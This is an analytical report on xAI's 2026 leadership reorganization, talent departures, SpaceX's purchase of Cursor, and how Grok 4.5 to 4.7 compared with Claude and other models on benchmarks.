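Musk was recruiting during the same weeks. He apologized on X to the "many talented people" whom xAI had turned down, some without an interview, and said he was going through the company's interview records with Baris Akis to find promising candidates. xAI also cut several of its recruiters around this time. No report gives a reason, though Musk may have blamed them for the earlier rejections.

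The hires of Milich, Ginsberg, Aman Gottumukkala and Chaplot all became public within about a week. Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026) reports that Milich and Ginsberg came from Cursor, which had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue, and would answer directly to Musk. Gottumukkala had founded Firebender, a coding assistant for Android developers, with a team of three. Business Today's *Indians in Musk's AI orbit* (2026) quotes his aim of building "the best coding AI" at SpaceX and xAI.

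Milich, Ginsberg and Gottumukkala had all built coding products, and coding was the weakness Musk kept talking about. They could improve how Grok's coding agent finds the right files, runs tests and shows its changes to the user. But a coding agent can't be much better than its underlying model. Chaplot was the only one of the four known for training large models, so improving the model depended more on him than on the others.

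### From products to stages

The April memo changed the basis on which xAI divided its work.

| Work | Leader in February | Leader in April |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's main model and voice | Madaan | Milich and Ginsberg for the products; Chaplot and Gupta for training |
| Coding | Kroiss | Li for post-training; no overall lead reported |
| Images and video | Zhang | Milich and Ginsberg for the product; Jia and Zhu for training |
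| Macrohard | Pohlen | None reported |
| Infrastructure and data | Kroiss, for machine learning infrastructure | Dueri for compute, Monson for data, Palmer for physical infrastructure, Madaan for tooling |

If Grok kept losing track of large programming projects, Kroiss would have been responsible for fixing it in February, when he oversaw both the coding models and much of the infrastructure. After the memo, Madaan's team might build a test that reproduces the failure, Chaplot's might add longer code files to the pre-training data, and Li's or Gupta's team might train the model on longer tasks. Milich and Ginsberg might change how the product feeds files to the model.

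The April arrangement suits a company whose products share a base model. A better pre-training run improves the chatbot, the voice product and the coding agent together, and the company needs only one team that knows how to do one. But nobody below Nicolls seems to have been responsible for coding as a whole, although coding was the reason for the upheaval. If Chaplot had wanted the chips for a long pre-training run while Gupta wanted them for reinforcement learning, Nicolls or Musk would have had to decide.

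Musk may have wanted a president partly so that someone else could make such decisions. Business Insider reports that he had at times managed dozens of people directly after the co-founders left, and a president could take over much of that work. But Nicolls was also in charge of Starlink, and Monson was director of Starlink software when he took on xAI's data. If they kept those jobs, they could give xAI only part of their time.

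#### Recruitment and continuity

In April, Nicolls put SpaceX managers in charge of compute and data, which resemble the large software systems they already ran. The stages of training went to people with a background in language models, none of whom came from SpaceX.

Chaplot was new to xAI, while Madaan had been there for two years and Gupta for more than one. Putting the newcomer in charge of pre-training makes some sense. A new base model starts from a new run, so a leader from outside can bring in methods from other companies without first learning every older system. Madaan's and Gupta's jobs depended more on knowing xAI's existing pipelines, graders and data. But Nicolls may simply have had few experienced people left to choose from.

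The appointments also show that Musk did not rebuild xAI entirely from the foundations. He replaced most of the senior leadership, but the company still relied on people such as Madaan and Gupta, who had learned how xAI worked under the co-founders and had helped build the version he said was wrong.

### Catching Claude

xAI told senior staff to "match Claude", Anthropic's family of models, according to accounts of the launch of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. As president, Nicolls presumably set or approved this goal. Business Insider's account of the April memo doesn't include the instruction, so it may come from another message.

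*Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026) relays a July Bloomberg report which suggests that staff took the goal seriously. Each major update from Anthropic became a new benchmark for Grok, and some internal Slack channels had Claude in their names. Two weeks after the memo, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI engineers were using Claude instead of Grok for their own coding.

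"Match Claude" is a clearer instruction than "build superintelligence", because engineers can give both models the same task and compare the results. But it doesn't specify which Claude model to match, or on which tasks. Anthropic also keeps improving Claude. If xAI needed six months to match one version and Anthropic released a better one every three, Grok would still be two versions behind when it matched the first. To catch up, xAI had to improve faster than Anthropic, which is much harder than reproducing what Anthropic has already done.

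The goal also suited some teams better than others. Gupta's team could respond to a new Claude model within weeks by adding training tasks in areas where Grok had fallen behind, but Chaplot's team couldn't move that quickly because a pre-training run takes months to prepare and carry out. A company that reacts to every rival release will tend to favor quick fixes in post-training, even when the real weakness is in the base model.

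### Musk's loyalists

By May, Musk had filled many senior posts with people he already knew. *Musk Turns to Loyalists to Rebuild xAI Ahead of SpaceX IPO*, a summary of a Bloomberg article, says they came from Tesla, Starlink, his brain-implant company Neuralink and his network of investors. The summary lists weak sales to businesses and continuing departures among xAI's difficulties.

Chaplot, Madaan and Gupta don't fit this description. The summary names none of them, and none is known to have worked for another Musk company before xAI. xAI appointed them for their technical experience, whereas Musk trusted the loyalists, who had run things for him before. Nicolls managed people from both groups. If a training lead and one of Musk's old associates disagreed, the associate could probably reach Musk more easily, though no report describes such a dispute.

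### Did xAI need better managers or fewer changes?

#### The case for the operators

xAI's low training efficiency is the best evidence that experienced operators could help. At the February meeting, executives advertised a training cluster equivalent to 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips as a reason for researchers to join. The roughly 11% utilization that The Information later reported would make such a cluster far less useful than its size suggests. Hiring a brilliant researcher doesn't repair a slow network or a cluster that keeps failing. Engineers who have kept a satellite network running might well be able to, and Chaplot's and Gupta's teams would then have more computing power without a single new chip.

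The April structure kept specialists in charge of training, so this case doesn't depend on rocket engineers understanding language models. The Next Web, which is very critical of Musk, accepts that his management style has produced extraordinary results in hardware, and much of xAI's trouble in the spring was closely related to hardware.

Later events offer some support. Banks (2026), writing in the newsletter The Signal, judged that the company had caught up with OpenAI by August, only five months after losing the last of its founders, and doubted that the model alone could explain this. But that month Musk told Cursor's staff, who had just joined SpaceX, that its AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) says that in November he reportedly renamed an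 engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". He may have been joking or trying to provoke them, but the name suggests he didn't think the rebuild had succeeded.

#### The case against more upheaval

Musk's critics argue that the constant changes were themselves the problem. The changes began well before SpaceX bought xAI. *The People Running Elon Musk's xAI*, an organization chart by Wayt that appears to date from late 2025, describes frequent reorganizations, demotions and firings as Musk pushed staff to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The February structure was therefore another attempt to catch up by reorganizing, which hadn't worked yet.

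Staff accounts show how this could slow the work down. *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*, based on Business Insider's interviews with current and former employees, describes Musk running a huge group chat at all hours, reassigning engineers and setting up "war rooms" for urgent projects. One person called the result a constant "fire drill". A former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* wrote that they had seen how "raw intelligence can get lobotomized by the finest human errors". This person had left xAI and was starting a business with other former colleagues, so was not a neutral witness, but current staff made similar complaints.

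The timing is a stronger concern. Madaan led Grok's main model for 56 days between the February meeting and the report on the memo. The illustrative training run described earlier would take 64 days at 11% utilization, not counting months of preparation. At that rate, a leader could start a large run and lose the job before seeing the result. The next leader would inherit the model, and xAI would learn little about whose decisions had been good.

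The Next Web argues that no amount of money can rebuild a research culture once its creators have gone. It concludes that xAI's trouble must have been organizational, because the co-founders left a company valued at $250 billion and backed by SpaceX's resources. But this assumes that all 11 co-founders chose to leave, and Musk appears to have pushed some of them out. Those who did choose to leave had other good reasons, which could have drawn them away from a well-run company too. Meta, for example, was reportedly offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years.

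#### How the two explanations fit together

The low utilization fits both accounts. It is an engineering fault that good operators can repair. One would also expect it after months of reassignments, because repairing it requires people who know the system well. Kroiss was responsible for machine learning infrastructure in February and had left by the end of March. Whoever took over his work would have had to learn the system before improving it.

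Nicolls could therefore have correctly identified the problems in April and still have made them worse by reorganizing again. His structure, with specialists running the training and operators running the machines, was reasonable. It mainly needed to last longer than the previous one.

According to commentary accompanying the summary of Bloomberg's May article, the AI business would still be in an emergency if Musk had to keep bringing in senior people from Tesla and SpaceX over the following three to six months. In June, an engineer from Starlink took over the human data team. In November, the company laid off around 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team, according to The Information. Chaplot, the only new recruit among the three training leads, had reportedly left in May.

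## What happened to the three leaders, their teams and Grok afterwards?

Chaplot left xAI within weeks of taking over pre-training, and by mid-May more than 50 people who worked on Grok had gone. Madaan's and Gupta's later careers are harder to trace. Grok improved sharply over the summer and came close to Anthropic's best public model in August, but had fallen behind again by November.

### Chaplot's exit

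The Information reported in May that Chaplot had left after roughly a month at xAI. How long he ran pre-training depends on when that month began. New India Abroad's copy of the post announcing his move is dated March 13. If he started that day, his month ended on April 13, five days after Business Insider reported on the memo. If he started at the end of March, he ran pre-training for about three weeks. He could have run it for a full month only if he joined just before Nicolls promoted him.

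Neither Chaplot nor xAI appears to have explained his exit, and it isn't clear whether he resigned or was dismissed. No source connects it to the arrival of Cursor, the coding startup. SpaceX obtained in late April an option to buy Cursor, and The Information reported a few weeks later that Cursor employees were visiting xAI's offices to discuss people's work and that new exits had followed. Chaplot may have left before those visits began.

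A few weeks is long enough to run many small experiments. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, as in the kind of test described earlier, would take about 18 minutes on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 11% utilization. Chaplot could have changed the data mixture or the design of a coming model, but he almost certainly didn't have time to plan a large run, finish it and learn from the result.

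### An adviser to Sarvam AI

Chaplot's next known job was with Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup that builds models for Indian languages. Sarvam announced his appointment at the end of July at Epoch, its first developer conference. Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot* (2026) describes the appointment as strengthening the research team, but "hires" in the title may overstate his role. According to AskFuzz's *iit bombay alumnus joins sarvam as ai adviser*, which summarizes Indian press reports, he became a "hands-on advisor" and would work from Palo Alto, California, where he already lived.

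In *Former xAI Engineer Devendra Singh Chaplot Joins Sarvam AI as Adviser*, Majumdar (2026) quotes Chaplot as looking forward to contributing to "India's frontier AI journey". The article gives no source for the quotation, which doesn't mention xAI. The announcement came about three months after Chaplot left xAI, so the adviser role isn't evidence of why he left.

The work is close to what xAI had wanted from him. At the conference, Sarvam said it was building a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch, for coding, cybersecurity and science. AskFuzz reports that Sarvam aimed to launch the model within six months. xAI had also advertised for pre-training staff to train trillion-parameter networks.

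Sarvam's budget is much smaller than xAI's. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the computing for three earlier models cost about $20 million in total, or slightly less. Sarvam had just raised $234 million, which would not pay for the illustrative training run described earlier at xAI's reported 11% utilization. Sarvam's model may need much less computation, depending on how many parameters are active for each token. Still, inefficient training that would delay xAI by several weeks could make a run unaffordable for Sarvam.

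Sarvam also says its 105-billion-parameter model performs as well as GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with 753 billion parameters, on its own tests of business tasks such as using tools. If independent tests confirm this, Chaplot joined another team that gets strong performance from a small model, as Mistral did in 2023.

### Who led pre-training before and after Chaplot?

The Next Web reports that Chaplot replaced Manuel Kroiss, the co-founder who left in late March, while other reports say Chaplot replaced Juntang Zhuang.

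Both names could be right. Kroiss may have been the executive responsible for pre-training while Zhuang ran the team day to day, which would be normal at a company where one co-founder looked after several technical areas. Zhuang could also have taken over when Kroiss left, or after Chaplot's short tenure. The accounts don't make clear which of these happened.

They also do not identify who took over from Chaplot. By mid-May, the pre-training team had reportedly shrunk to a handful of people. Nicolls had reorganized xAI around the stages of training in April. If the reports are accurate, the first stage had hardly any staff a few weeks later, which was a more basic problem than finding a new leader.

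A handful of good engineers can still pre-train a model. *Mistral 7B* has 18 authors, and some of them probably worked on things other than pre-training. xAI's data and compute teams would also have done some of the work without counting as pre-training staff. But a small team can run fewer experiments at once, and it loses more when one person leaves, because that person may be the only one who knows why the last run failed.

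### More than 50 departures

The Information counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on Grok and left since SpaceX bought xAI in February, or about one every two days. The count includes layoffs and firings as well as resignations, but excludes the co-founders.

At least 11 of these people went to Meta and at least 7 to Thinking Machines Lab, the company Chaplot had left in March. Together they make up about a third of the total. xAI itself chose to remove some of the others, so Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* overstates rivals' role when it gives the impression that all 50 left to join other technology companies.

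Stocktwits also reports that xAI previously had 200 researchers, and that the leaders of the teams for coding, world models and Grok's voice features left in May. (A world model predicts how a scene will change, which makes it useful for generating video or simulated environments.) The 50 people who left over about three and a half months included some engineers, so xAI probably lost less than a quarter of its researchers in that time.

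Losing three team leaders in a month may have done more damage than the number of departures alone would indicate. Nicolls had only just moved the voice product to Milich and Ginsberg, who would have depended on the person who understood it. The three exits also weaken a favorable explanation for the 50 departures, that xAI was mainly removing weak performers. A company may want to replace some leaders, but it is unlikely to plan on losing three within weeks of a reorganization.

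The closest thing to a public explanation comes from current and former employees, who complained to Business Insider about sudden reassignments and constant emergencies. Those complaints would explain a resignation, but those employees weren't necessarily among the 50 who left. Some of the 50 may have received better offers.

Gupta's part of the company lost people as well. Dustin Tran, who had publicly explained how xAI trained Grok 4.1, has left. Jack Garabedian took over the human data team in June, weeks before the release of Grok 4.5, so he probably inherited most of the human data for that model.

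### Where are Madaan and Gupta now?

A copy of Madaan's website archived on May 25, nearly seven weeks after Business Insider reported on the memo, describes him as an "AI Engineer and Researcher at xAI". This is weak evidence that he was still there, because the text may well be a year or more old. It mentions neither his February job running Grok's main model nor his April one, and it uses the word "researcher", which Musk said in the summer of 2025 that xAI was abolishing.

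The leader of Grok's voice team reportedly left in May. This was probably someone other than Madaan, who had led the team from February until Nicolls took it away from him in April.

Even less information is available about Gupta, whom the bibliography DBLP lists as affiliated with xAI, without dates. It is therefore unconfirmed whether either man still works for the company in December 2026 or kept the post he received in April. This matters when judging the appointments, because Grok's three main summer releases came three to six months after the memo.

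### SpaceX buys Cursor

In late April, two weeks after the report on the memo, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. This arrangement suited SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public and could see how well the two companies worked together before deciding whether to buy.

The price was 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue of $2 billion and about a quarter of xAI's reported $250 billion valuation. xAI had hired Milich and Ginsberg, two experienced product leaders, from Cursor the month before. Those hires evidently weren't enough, and SpaceX was now prepared to buy the whole company, including its customer base and engineering team.

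Shortly after its shares began trading in June, SpaceX exercised the option to buy Cursor and expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). At that point the public had not seen anything the two companies had built together, though SpaceX presumably knew how the joint model was progressing. The deal appears to have closed on schedule. By mid-August, Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026) referred to the "recent Cursor acquisition", and Musk addressed Cursor's staff as new colleagues that month.

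Cursor could help train a model as well as sell one. Programmers who use an AI coding tool accept some of its suggestions, correct others and reject the rest. With their permission, an AI developer can turn those choices into rewards for reinforcement learning, and unfinished jobs into new training tasks. The amount of this data that went into Grok is not public.

### Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

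On July 8, SpaceXAI and Cursor introduced Grok 4.5, the first model they had trained together (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX did not yet own Cursor, which Peers called a "soon-to-be subsidiary" in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

Grok 4.5 is a mixture of experts with 1.5 trillion total parameters, three times as many as Grok 4.3, according to *马斯克Grok重回牌桌* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The article doesn't give the number of active parameters, which determines most of the training cost. It reports that Musk promised to release a new model every month for the rest of 2026.

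Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, scored Grok 4.5 at 54 on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. That was 16 points higher than Grok 4.3. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher, which put Grok's developer third among developers and ahead of Google.

Two more releases followed at intervals of five to six weeks.

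| Model | Release in 2026 | Standing with Artificial Analysis | Claude models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | Score of 54, fourth place | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | About level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max | Fable 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | Fourth at best by mid-November | Fable 5.2 |

SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.6 had reached the level of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which was nearly right. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 was essentially even with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and just behind Fable 5. In July, Artificial Analysis had put GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Fable 5, so Grok 4.6 was probably only a point or two behind Fable 5.

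Musk then predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive within three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". Deutscher reported its launch on September 21, nearly six weeks after Grok 4.6. It may have beaten every model that existed when Musk made the prediction, but its rivals had released newer ones since. In November, Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Google's new model ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so Grok 4.7 was fourth at best.

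Grok 4.7 appears to be the newest main Grok model as of early December. If so, Musk's monthly schedule lasted from July to September.

### How close did Grok come to matching Claude?

xAI's staff had instructions to match Claude, and coding was the area where Musk most wanted to catch up. Grok came closest there. Artificial Analysis also tests coding agents, which combine a model with the software that lets it open files and run commands. Grok 4.5 scored 76 when it ran inside Grok Build, the company's own agent. This was about the same as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and just below Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. In March, Musk had said xAI should overtake its competitors on coding by the middle of the year. A week into July, it had almost drawn level.

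Sources differ on how Grok 4.5 compares with the Opus models. Constellation Research calls it equal to Opus 4.8. The article in 华尔街见闻 rates it roughly level with the older Opus 4.7 in overall coding ability, but ahead of Opus 4.8 on one test, DeepSWE Bench 1.0. Artificial Analysis placed Opus 4.8 ahead, and its comparison is the most useful of the three because it ran a broad set of tests itself.

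Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task, about a ninth of the $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Enthusiastic users had put the ratio at one seventeenth.

Part of the saving came from the model and part from its price. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Grok 4.5 reportedly used less than a quarter of the tokens that Opus 4.8 needed at its highest setting. That is a technical advantage, because fewer tokens mean less computation and a shorter wait. The price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens is a business decision, and a company short of customers may accept a low profit or a loss. Within about a week, other models were also cheap to use, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 per task and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26.

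The fairest way to judge the goal is by how quickly xAI caught up, since Anthropic kept releasing new models. Anthropic says it released its Claude model Fable 5 on June 9, and Grok nearly equaled it on August 12, about two months later. This was a large improvement for a company that had called itself "clearly behind" in April. But Grok 4.7 could not keep up with the next round of releases, so xAI had not shown that it could improve as quickly as Anthropic.

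### Who deserves the credit?

Grok 4.5 came out three months after the memo and was much better than Grok 4.3, but the dates don't support attributing it to the April appointments, at least for pre-training.

Nobody outside the company knows when the training of Grok 4.5 began. If post-training and testing took four weeks before the release, pre-training ended around June 10. The illustrative run described earlier, scaled down to a model of this size, takes about 53 days at 11% utilization and 15 days at 40%, which would put the start of pre-training around April 18 or May 26, respectively. Chaplot may have been in charge on the earlier date but had left by the later one. A different number of chips or amount of training data could also move the start by weeks.

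Even if Chaplot was there when it began, he might have inherited the plan from Kroiss or Zhuang. He might also have improved the data for a later model. Grok 4.7 had a new base model, so some of his decisions could still have affected it five months after he left, though no one outside xAI could tell.

Gupta seems to have a better claim to credit, because reinforcement learning can improve coding within weeks and he ran that work in April. But Beibin Li led post-training for code, Cursor helped train the model, and it isn't certain that Gupta was still in his post in July. Madaan's tools may have sped up everyone's experiments, which wouldn't appear as a separate gain. Dueri's compute team may have made the chips more efficient. Grok 4.5 was also three times the size of Grok 4.3, and larger models usually perform better even without new ideas.

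Money and chips also seem to explain part of Grok's recovery. Axios reported that Meta, which had also spent a long time in the second tier, released a much stronger model in the same week as Grok 4.6. Meta had hired some of xAI's former staff but had not adopted Nicolls's structure. Both companies were wealthy and had large computing clusters, and they caught up at about the same time.

SpaceXAI could answer some of this internally, for example by training small models with and without Cursor's data or by applying the new post-training method to the old base model. Such tests would show how much each change contributed, but not how much each manager did, because several people usually shape a change before it reaches the final model, and some of those behind Grok 4.5 had probably left by the time it came out.
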